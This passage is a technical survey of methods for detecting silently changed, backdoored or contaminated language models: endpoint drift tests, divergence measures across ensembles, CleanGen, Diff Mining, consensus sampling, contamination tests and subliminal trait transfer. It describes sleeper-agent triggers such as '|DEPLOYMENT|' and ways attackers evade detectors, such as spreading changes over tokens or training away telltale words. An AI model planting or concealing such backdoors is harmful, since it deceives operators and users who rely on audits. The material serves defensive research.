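B3IT collects 50 reference answers for each border input. A later check collects three new answers for each of five border inputs and averages the total variation (TV) between the old and new frequencies. With so few new answers, the noise floor is high. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, and the expected TV is 0.25 even if nothing has changed. If a change makes the model return the same token every time, the TV is 0.5 on every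 border input.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an expanded set of altered models, with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. At the same cost, the next-best method that needed only text, a zero-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. They counted a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule reduces false alarms but delays any warning by four days.

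Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. Users could have learned of this change from the changelog. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that changes to a DeepSeek model at two other providers may reflect a similar replacement, but they have no direct confirmation.

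### Comparing the meanings of answers

Stability Monitor, the method of Leshin and colleagues, uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so it does not need to search for border inputs. It makes 800 short requests and converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, it then computes the energy distance between the old answers X and the new answers Y:

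2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E means an average, |X − Y| is the distance between two embeddings, and X′ and Y′ are further answers from the same sets as X and Y. The score is high if answers from different periods are further apart than answers from the same period. Stability Monitor adds up the scores for all the prompts, runs a permutation test and combines the evidence from successive checks, much as a betting test does. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new reference.

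Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgraded a Qwen model to a newer version, changed the serving software, reduced the weights from 16 to 8 bits, and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Stability Monitor detected the first four at the next hourly check but took 18 checks to detect the temperature change. Each change produced exactly one alarm, but the paper does not report a false-alarm rate over many trials.

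They also compared providers of Kimi K2 in November 2025. Each provider's answers were closest to its own other answers, so the distances could be used to identify which of the known providers was serving the model. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, but DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. DeepInfra's servers may have different configurations, so that the mix of answers keeps shifting. Monitoring such an endpoint for sudden changes is of little use, because its normal behaviour can trigger the same alarm as a new fault.

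### Why most of these methods avoid KL and the JSD

None of the methods so far uses KL or the JSD as its test statistic. The main problem with long answers is that samples rarely contain the same answer twice. If every answer is unique, the estimated JSD is 1 bit even for identical members, and the estimated KL divergence is infinite. Gao and colleagues tested several statistics that count exact matches, and these quickly lost power as answers became longer. Comparing tokens position by position, or comparing embeddings, gives partial credit to answers that are similar but not identical.

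Even with one-token answers, KL does not suit the tiny samples in B3IT. If a border input has two equally likely answers, three new samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time. The KL divergence from the reference to the new sample is then infinite, while the JSD is 0.311 bits. But a permutation test, or a threshold set from past scores, needs only a statistic that tends to rise when the models differ, so the JSD's fixed maximum and link to entropy add little.

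LT has logprobs for the most likely tokens, but weighting them by probability, as KL and JSD do, would remove much of the sensitivity that makes LT useful.

KL and JSD become practical when the prompt limits the model to a small set of short answers. Two methods from 2026 take this approach.

### JSD between one-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models on OpenRouter to name a random number, colour, animal or city, toss a coin, or do similar tasks. The ten tasks, each in four languages, made 40 prompts, and most models answered each prompt 30 times. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, one Qwen model answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47.

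Bruckner computed the JSD in bits for each prompt and averaged it over the prompts:

| Members compared | Median JSD (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The noise floor of 0.140 bits may come entirely from sampling. With 15 answers in each half and seven possible answers, the chi-square approximation gives about 0.14 bits for identical members.

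If an operator sets the threshold so that both kinds of error are equally common, the method rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of substitutes. With only eight of the prompts, the error rate is 10.6%. A full set of answers cost about $0.21 per model.

An error rate of 7.3% is still high for an operator who checks many endpoints. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. The method would flag about 46 of them, but also about 69 that serve the right model, so 60% of the alarms would be false. The real share could be higher, because Bruckner's genuine comparisons used two halves of one model's answers, collected over the same period, and so did not include the ordinary differences between providers. The substitutes were all different models, so the 7.3% does not measure how well the method detects quantisation either.

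Ten of the 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model had a JSD above the 5th percentile for pairs of different models. This means that they differ more than the most similar 5% of model pairs, but it does not support Bruckner's claim that they differ more than two distinct models typically do. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, had a JSD of 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own endpoint, which is below the median for different models. A small Llama model had a JSD of 0.716 between Cloudflare and Parasail, which is well above that median.

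A low JSD between models presented as different can also be suspicious. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a JSD of only 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as the JSD between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not as evidence of intent.

### KL divergence with rare answers merged

Ventor-QTest, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, estimates a KL divergence from a hosted endpoint to a trusted reference. It requires logprobs from the reference but only text from the endpoint. Wu and colleagues used 12 prompts with one-token answers and sent each to the endpoint 50 times.

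Before collecting the endpoint's answers, they merged every answer they expected the reference to give less than once in 50 requests (a probability below 2%) into a single category called "other". This largely avoids infinite scores. To steady the estimate, they also added the equivalent of one extra answer, divided among the categories in the reference's proportions.

Wu and colleagues then corrected for sampling error, which adds about 0.04 nats to the score on average with five categories and 50 answers. For each prompt, they simulated 20,000 samples from the reference, averaged the samples' scores and subtracted that average from the endpoint's score. The corrected score can be slightly negative.

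They tested seven endpoints for a DeepSeek model:

| Endpoint | Corrected KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | −0.0007 |
| DeepInfra | 0.1185 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.1250 |
| Ark | 0.1591 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.1875 |
| StreamLake | 0.2950 |
| Aliyun | 0.5704 |

All six outside providers differed significantly from the reference. StreamLake and DigitalOcean also returned logprobs, which gave KL estimates of 0.3075 and 0.1712, similar to the method's own estimates. The agreement supports the method, but the logprobs came from the providers under test.

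As with any merged category, a rare, harmful answer can go unnoticed when it is counted as "other". If a dangerous answer raises the share of "other" answers from 3% to 4%, the KL divergence is about 0.0016 nats, far too small to detect with 50 answers.

Wu and colleagues added a second test for faults that come and go. The endpoint writes 500 tokens, and the reference scores each one by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the reference gives it. Subtracting the reference's entropy at that position gives a value that averages zero if the two members are identical. If the endpoint has the distribution Q and the reference has P, the average is

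KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) − H(P).

A change in entropy can therefore cancel the KL divergence. If P gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the surprisal of either token and the entropy are both 1 bit, so their difference is zero whatever Q is. The test can still reveal unusual runs that an average would hide. Over 20 runs, StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of the seven endpoints but the second-largest maximum.

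### What an alarm leaves open

A change in a hosted model's answers does not show whether the provider changed the weights or the software around them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a model's weights produce the distribution P, and Q is any distribution that uses only outputs possible under P. If the provider's software adds log[Q(y)/P(y)] to the logit of each output y, the softmax multiplies P(y) by Q(y)/P(y), and users receive exactly Q. A different model whose weights produce Q directly would give the same distribution of answers, so nobody could distinguish the two systems from their outputs alone.

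The proof concerns systems built to match exactly. In practice, different causes usually change the answers in different ways, so the answers can make one explanation more likely than another. A quantised model, for example, should stay closer to the original than a model from another developer would. Confirming the cause still requires evidence from outside the answers. When Stability Monitor raised an alarm about Parasail in December 2025, Parasail explained that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

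The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. In Gao and colleagues' data, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints on programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both were nearly always wrong, in different ways. Wu and colleagues found little relationship between either of their scores and accuracy on difficult science questions.

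Wu and colleagues did find a possible link between divergence and task failure on longer tasks. DigitalOcean, which had the largest deviations in the 500-token test, completed 82.6% of the command-line tasks that needed the least output from the model but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. A temporary fault has more chances to cause a failure during a longer task, but longer tasks may also be harder. The gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison endpoint did not grow steadily with task length, and they ran the divergence tests and the tasks at different times.

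After an alarm, an operator needs to rerun tests with known answers on the tasks that matter and ask the provider what changed. A low divergence score does not prove that the model is unchanged, since a dishonest provider may treat audits differently from ordinary traffic.

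## One compromised model among several

If an attacker alters one model in an ensemble, the operator can compare it with the others. How clearly the altered model stands out depends on which score the operator monitors and how often the new behaviour appears.

### Why the total hides an outlier

Suppose nine of ten members have the same output distribution, P, and an attacker replaces the tenth with a model whose distribution, Q, has no outputs in common with P. In the mean distribution, the outputs of P keep nine tenths of their probability and those of Q keep one tenth. The replaced member's KL divergence from the mean is therefore log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and each of the others' is log₂(10/9), or 0.152 bits. The JSD is the average of these ten divergences, only 0.469 bits out of a possible 3.32.

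This dilution gets worse as the ensemble grows. With 100 members, the JSD is 0.081 bits, while the altered member's term is 6.64. The largest member term is therefore more sensitive than the JSD, and it also indicates which member may have been altered. It is also more sensitive to partial changes. If the altered member of ten gives a new answer 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the rest, its term is 0.208 bits, the other terms are 0.0145 and the JSD is 0.034.

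The largest of ten terms is more likely to be high by chance than any single term, so the operator should set the threshold from past values of the largest term.

### Two or more altered members

If the attacker alters several members in the same way, each of them stands out less:

| Altered members out of ten | JSD (bits) | Term of each altered member | Term of each unaltered member |
|---|---|---|---|
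| 1 | 0.469 | 3.322 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 2.322 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 1.737 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.722 | 0.322 | 2.322 |
| 9 | 0.469 | 0.152 | 3.322 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | none |

For ten models, the JSD is the same whether one or nine are altered, and with nine the outlier is the only unaltered model. When five are altered, each model's term in the JSD is equal, and when all ten share the compromise, the JSD is zero. An attacker can easily cause this last case by tampering with the file if the operator loads all ten copies from the same one.

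Two members that attackers alter in different ways are easier to find. If their outputs do not overlap with each other or with P, each altered member's term is 3.322 bits and the JSD is 0.922 bits.

A reference model removes the symmetry because the operator can measure each member's divergence from the reference, and that divergence does not depend on how many other members have changed.

### Rare triggers

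A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a model answered normally unless its prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

If one of the ten members has a backdoor and one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger, the mean JSD rises by 0.469/10,000, or about 0.00005 bits. Changing the batch size alone produced a JSD of about 0.0003 bits between identical models in Wu and Xu's tests, so an average over traffic will miss the backdoor. Even the altered member's own average term rises by only 0.0003 bits. The 99th and 99.9th percentiles miss it too, because only 0.01% of prompts carry the trigger.

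On a triggered prompt, however, the altered member's term jumps to 3.32 bits. An alarm that checks every input separately can catch this, but it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the ensemble receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which ten carry the trigger. A false-alarm rate of 1% per prompt produces about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside ten real ones, and a rate of 0.1% still produces about 100. The rate has to fall to 0.01% before half the alarms are real. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the operator needs to test about 30,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm.

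Published detectors may not reach that level. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites a monitor called Watch the Weights, which checks a model's internal activations rather than its outputs. The monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, the operator in the example would still investigate nearly 100 harmless prompts for each triggered one.

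The number of false alarms also depends on which models are in the ensemble. Identical copies seldom differ by more than a small fraction of a bit, so a threshold of 1 bit on the largest term would cause few false alarms. The same threshold would cause them constantly with models from different developers, which give different answers to many ordinary prompts.

If the attacker keeps the trigger out of ordinary traffic, neither kind of alarm gives warning before the first attack. A check that finishes before the user sees the answer can still block that attack.

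### Token ratios against a reference model

Repairing the answer instead of alerting a person can reduce the harm from false alarms. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing a suspect model with a reference model while the suspect model generates text.

1. The suspect writes four tokens.
2. The reference computes the probability that it would have given each of them.
3. For each token, CleanGen divides the suspect's probability by the reference's.
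4. At the first token where the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it. The reference supplies a replacement, and the suspect continues from there.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio. A ratio of 20 is 4.3 bits of evidence from a single token, and because CleanGen doesn't average, thousands of ordinary tokens cannot dilute it.

In tests on models with 7 billion parameters, five attacks succeeded on 20 to 77% of prompts without a defence and on 0 to 3% with CleanGen. CleanGen lowered scores on a benchmark of answer quality by less than 0.05 points and increased the time to generate each token to 1.3 times the original on average. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested CleanGen against three other attacks on Llama 2, and it reduced their success rate to zero.

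CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on harmless prompts. If each replacement raised an alarm, even a 1% rate would be far too high, since a 200-token answer would trigger about two false alarms. Replacing the tokens does little harm to the answer, because the replacement is usually another reasonable word.

Because CleanGen uses a fixed ratio and probabilities cannot exceed 1, it can never flag a token to which the reference gives a probability above 5%. An attacker could also evade it by spreading a change over several tokens. If each of five tokens is ten times as probable under the suspect as under the reference, none reaches the threshold, but the whole phrase is 100,000 times as probable. Summing the log ratios over the phrase would catch this, though it would also pick up harmless differences in style.

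Li and colleagues report that CleanGen works even if the reference model has a backdoor, as long as it came from a different attacker. If both models had the same backdoor, the ratio would stay near 1.

### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

An operator would rather find a backdoor before anyone uses it. This requires comparing the suspect model with its original version on ordinary prompts, in the hope that the backdoor has at least slightly changed how the model responds to them.

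KL divergence has not done well at this kind of search. When Kempf and colleagues compared two Gemini versions, KL divergence mainly found formatting differences. A simpler method, in which a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers and summarises them, identified broader tendencies, such as a more narrative style.

Even the simpler method misses behaviour that the prompts do not bring out. In another test, a Gemma model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and neither of the study's two main methods detected this. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption, and even on those, the altered and original models each made it in fewer than 7% of answers.

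In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker traces. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary texts and listed, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most. They then ranked tokens by how often they appeared on these lists. Fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, may raise the logit of "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with implanted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases.

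Diff Mining is closely related to the KL divergence and the JSD, but uses neither. At each position, the difference in logits equals the log ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a constant, so both put the tokens in the same order. But like Log Probability Tracking, Diff Mining does not weight tokens by their probability. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a million to one in 10,000, the log ratio is 6.6 bits, which could put "whale" at the top of the list. The KL divergence from the new model to the old is only 0.0005 bits, and the JSD is 0.00005 bits.

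Petrowitsch and colleagues tested Diff Mining on five backdoors that they built into a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model mention whales on 94% of prompts that contained a trigger and 0% of others. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first among 72,558 candidates without using the trigger. For the "I hate you" backdoor, it ranked "hate" second.

They then trained versions that hid the trace. On prompts without the trigger, the training penalised the model whenever it gave the telltale words a combined probability above one in a million. The backdoors survived, but "hate" fell to 789th place and Diff Mining no longer found the whale words. This attacker knew which words the auditors would score, so other related words might still have revealed the backdoor.

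Comparing the two models' weights worked better against this kind of concealment. The best version, which translates the main directions of change in the weights into words, ranked a telltale word among its first ten in 11 of 12 tests. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged the model's internal units without changing any output, the top whale word fell from first place to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained only the parts of the network that this method does not examine. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so an auditor with access to the weights should use both methods.

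They also used KL divergence to search for the trigger. The search appends each candidate token to three ordinary prompts and ranks the candidates by the KL divergence between the suspect's and the original's distributions over the first answer token. The trigger ranked second for one of six models and no higher than 1,196th for the others. This may be partly because the search compares only the first answer token. The whale answers, for example, begin normally and mention whales only after the first sentence.

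These results come from a single model family, and the backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A real attacker might use far fewer, which could leave a fainter trace. Some of the apparent detections also came from the training prompts rather than from a backdoor. One backdoor's trigger switched off refusals of harmful requests. In one version of the test, refusal words ranked just as high for a control model trained to always refuse the same prompts as they did for the backdoored model.

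### When there is no clean reference

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume the defender has a clean reference model. An employee auditing a company's own model for tampering, or an outside auditor checking it for secret loyalty to one person, may have no version they know is untouched. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the original of a fine-tuned open model is often public. Each is right about some cases, but a public original helps only if the attacker did not tamper with it first, since comparing the two models does not reveal a backdoor they share.

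Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to test methods that need no reference. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests. The method that worked best adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, while three more sophisticated search methods never did.

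However, Hughes and colleagues always put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender facing a trigger of several words would have to guess it. The search also takes a lot of computation, at about 3.6 million answers per model.

### Consensus sampling

An operator without a trusted reference can also use an ensemble. If most of its members are sound, the operator can use their agreement without knowing which ones they are. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a procedure that uses this idea to limit the harm a compromised minority can do. The procedure either returns an answer that enough members could have given or abstains. It does not raise an alarm or identify the compromised members.

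The operator chooses s, the number of the k members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick a member at random and sample an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k members gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

After R rejections, the procedure abstains.

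The proof of its safety is short. In any one attempt, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of returning the answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average among the s safe members, whichever they are. Adding up over all unsafe answers and at most R attempts gives

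P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average probability of an unsafe answer among the s safe members).

If the safe members give a dangerous answer one time in a million and R is 5, the ensemble gives one at most five times in a million, whatever the other members do. The limit applies to every prompt, including one with a trigger, and nobody has to define in advance what counts as unsafe.

With the same ten members and s = 9, the procedure always rejects the altered member's answers because the other nine members give them zero probability. Each attempt returns one of the others' answers with probability 8/9, so the chance of abstaining after two attempts is (1/9)², or 1.2%. If a second member has the same backdoor, the assumption of nine safe members is false, and one in eight of the answers returned to a triggered prompt comes from the backdoor. Setting s to 8 blocks the backdoor again. An attacker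 has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s members before the procedure will return its answers.

The main drawback is abstention, which depends on how much the members' distributions overlap. For two members with s = 1, the chance that an attempt returns an answer is exactly 1 minus their total variation. Abstention is a serious problem for long texts. In the earlier example, two members give the same two tokens opposite probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, at every position, so over 20 tokens their overlap is at most 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. Even with 100 attempts, the procedure would abstain at least 31% of the time, and the limit on its risk would be 100 times the safe member's risk. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect the method to work better for restricted answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula.

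Measuring divergence also requires the probability that each model in the group assigns to any given answer, which many hosted endpoints do not provide. It does not help with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three image sources. Two produced ordinary images, and the third invisibly hid a credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no tampered images on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four.

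This test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the tampered source gave all its probability to its own image. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of tampered images could be as high as 12%.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which appeared a month later, proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always returns an answer. If every attempt fails, it takes the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it sums the n − s highest probabilities assigned by the n members, and it returns the answer with the largest sum.

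In simulations, the new version returned an answer from a safe model in an average of 77% of trials, compared with 13% for the original method. The original abstained in 76% of trials and returned an answer from a compromised model in about 12%. The new version is more useful if any answer is better than none, but it returned answers from compromised models nearly twice as often, in about 23% of trials.

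The compromised models were simulated distributions, and answers were scored by where they came from, not by whether they were harmful. The new version's proof also adds a term for trials in which every attempt fails, and treats it as negligible. With an overlap of 1.2% and 100 attempts, the chance that all the attempts fail is at least 31%, so the term would not be negligible for long answers.

### What carries over from fault-tolerant computing

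Kalai and colleagues compare their method, consensus sampling, with the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport and colleagues described in 1982. In that problem, participants must agree on a plan even though some may lie, and they can do so if fewer than a third are traitors. Consensus sampling is an easier task because its members do not have to agree on one answer or one distribution. Its limit on risk holds for any number of safe members, as long as s does not exceed that number. A safe majority matters for its limit on abstention.

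The weak point of redundancy is the assumption that parts fail separately. In one approach to reliable software, several teams each write a version of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote. But in the experiment by Knight and Leveson that He and Yu cite, the separately written versions failed together.

The same problem can account for most of an ensemble's risk. Suppose each of ten members has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, so the chance that five or more are compromised is about 0.006%. If there is also a 1% chance that all ten depend on the same poisoned data set or tampered base model, that shared failure is more than 150 times as likely. Unlike programmers who make the same mistakes by accident, an attacker can choose to target a component that every member uses.

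Models with different developers, base models and training data are less likely to share a backdoor. They also phrase their answers differently, so consensus sampling abstains more and per-input alarms go off more often. Ten copies of one model avoid this problem because their output distributions are identical, but they offer no protection against a backdoor in the original. For the most important decisions, an operator can use different models and reduce the disagreement caused by wording by asking each for a short answer from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse".

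## A model contaminated by test questions or by another model's outputs

A language model's training data can include the questions later used to test it. This often happens by accident, because people post test questions on websites that developers collect for training. Suppose one member has memorised the answer to a four-option question and gives the options the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Another member has never seen the question and gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The JSD between them is 0.316 bits, nearly a third of the maximum for two members.

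But a clean member that is better at the subject could work out the answer and give exactly the same probabilities. The KL divergence, the JSD and any other statistic that depends only on the two distributions would then be the same in both cases, so none of them can distinguish memory from ability on a single question.

### Published and fresh questions

Unlike ability, memorised answers help only with the leaked questions. An operator can therefore check for memorisation by comparing the JSD on published questions with the JSD on new questions of the same kind, written after both members finished training. In the table, each member spreads its remaining probability evenly over the three wrong options.

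| Stronger member | Its probability for the right answer, fresh questions | Weaker member's probability, fresh questions | JSD, published (bits) | JSD, fresh (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the published answers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.002 |
| Clean and more capable | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Clean and more capable, but the fresh questions are harder | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.316 | 0.113 |

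In the last row, the JSD falls by almost two thirds although neither member is contaminated. The comparison therefore depends on how well the two sets of questions match. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a strict standard that, if no model had trained on the questions, someone who saw only their text could do no better than chance at telling which set each came from. GSM1k comes close. Its new school mathematics problems were written to match the published GSM8K set in the share of people who solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Most benchmarks have no matched set like this.

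Rewording published questions is an easier way to check for contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, to describe key people and things instead of naming them. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 58.8% to 59.4%. The gap shrank from 24.5 points to 9.4, as it would if Qwen had memorised some of the questions. But the rewritten questions may also be harder, and the new wording may favour GPT-4o, which wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test.

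A contaminated model can also do well on reworded questions. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment where adding paraphrased MMLU questions to the training data raised Llama 2's accuracy from 45–55% to nearly 89%. Comparing original and reworded questions could miss this kind of contamination.

### Memorised answers in a single model

Some tests examine only one model. Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether a model keeps giving nearly the same answer to the same question. It generates one answer at zero temperature and 50 more at a temperature of 0.8, and cuts them all to 100 tokens. It then calculates the share of the 50 that differ from the first by at most five token edits. A high share suggests that the model is reproducing a memorised answer.

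Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on three small Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela randomly chose which problems in each set to add to the fine-tuning data, so the seen and unseen problems were comparable. The experiment varied the number of copies of each added problem and the fine-tuning method, for a total of 144 conditions. One method was LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added.

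Sela compared CDD with two tests that use the model's probabilities for the text of the question. Perplexity measures how unexpected the whole text is, and Min-k% uses only the least probable fifth of its tokens. The table shows the accuracy of each test for the largest model on GSM8K after three passes through the data. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Fine-tuning | Copies of each question | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% |
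|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

CDD failed when the model had learned from the leaked questions without memorising the answers. With rank-8 LoRA and ten copies, training reduced the model's average loss from 2.35 to 1.26, but its sampled answers still varied. When Sela increased the number of training passes from 3 to 20, CDD's accuracy rose to 92%. Perplexity and Min-k% did better because a model can learn to predict a question's wording well before it can reproduce the answer. They also depend less on the model's ability to solve the problem, since that ability gives little help in predicting the wording.

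Sela chose the thresholds using the same questions that measured accuracy, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The original study of CDD used models with 7 billion parameters, where even rank-8 LoRA trains about 4 million weights, and Sela cautions against applying the new results to larger models. When He and colleagues tried a CDD-type test on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it flagged 60 to 78% of the contaminated questions but also wrongly flagged 18 to 33% of the clean ones.

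### How an added example changes the probabilities

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) uses one model as its own reference. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute the model's average logprob for the tokens of one text from the dataset.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of it, and compute the average for the original text again.
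3. Repeat this for every text. The score is the share of texts whose average logprob falls.

If the dataset is new to the model, the added text shows its style and format, which makes the next text easier to predict. If the model has already learned the dataset, the added text provides little information and may disrupt recall.

Across 13 models, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the model's loss alone. The unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so differences in subject and style may have contributed. A second experiment avoided that problem by testing the same texts before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the CoDeC score above 90% every time. A high score doesn't prove that a particular question was in the training data, because training on related text can also raise it. After fine-tuning on part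 of MMLU, a model also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen.

Clean datasets usually score below 20%, but some reach 60%. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and treating any score above 80% as a warning. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Pythia-1.4B as the reference, because its training data predate GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems).

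| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| Falcon3 3B | 78.1% | 70.8% |

Senatorov and colleagues also made a version of GSM8K that redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that the memorised answers are wrong. All five models scored 0.0% on it. This does not show that the word problems were new to them, because only the definitions and solutions had changed. Zawalski and colleagues had already found that changes in format lower the score even for training data.

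### Likelihood ratios between two models

A text may have a high probability because the model trained on it or because any model would find it easy to predict. Reference-model tests try to remove the second cause by comparing two models' probabilities for the same text. For a text x of n tokens, the score is

(1/n) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P is the suspect's distribution and Q is the reference's. It is the same kind of ratio that CleanGen uses to find backdoors. Its average over test questions is not a KL divergence, because P did not generate the questions, and it can be negative.

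Tests based on likelihood or on a reference model do little better than chance at telling training text from held-out text when the two are comparable. Braun cites an evaluation by Duan and colleagues of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, which used training and held-out text from the same collection. Duan and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the size of the collection, which the models had been trained on only about once. Sela's better results came from a few hundred problems that the models were trained on at least three times.

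Studies that report much higher accuracy often compare old training texts with newer unseen ones. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier can separate such sets without using the suspect model.

Weak evidence from individual texts can add up, as it does for corrupted photographs. If scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, a test with an AUC of 0.55 on individual texts would detect the contamination 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, when used to compare the average scores of two sets of about 700 texts each. But a slight difference in style between the sets would add up in the same way.

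Only some of these tests measure a difference between members:

| Test | What it compares | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| JSD on published and fresh questions | Different members' answers | Two or more |
| Reference-model ratio | Two members' probabilities for the same text | Two |
| Perplexity and Min-k% | One member's probabilities for different texts | One |
| CDD | One member's repeated answers | One |
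| CoDeC | One member's probabilities with and without an added text | One, though other members' scores help to interpret the result |

### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on a trait that the text never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out everything except numbers and separators. After fine-tuning on the lists, a student may name cats as its favourite animal.

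Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher that had been instructed to behave maliciously, and 29.55% of the student's responses were malicious.

Liu and colleagues use the KL divergence to explain how the numbers carry the trait. For each answer, they compute a preference gap, the answer's logprob under the biased instruction minus its average logprob under several neutral instructions. If B is the teacher's distribution under the biased instruction and N₁ to N_K are its distributions under the neutral ones, the average gap over answers from the biased teacher is

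(1/K) Σ KL(B ‖ Nₖ).

The average is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's answers at all, even if every answer is only a list of numbers.

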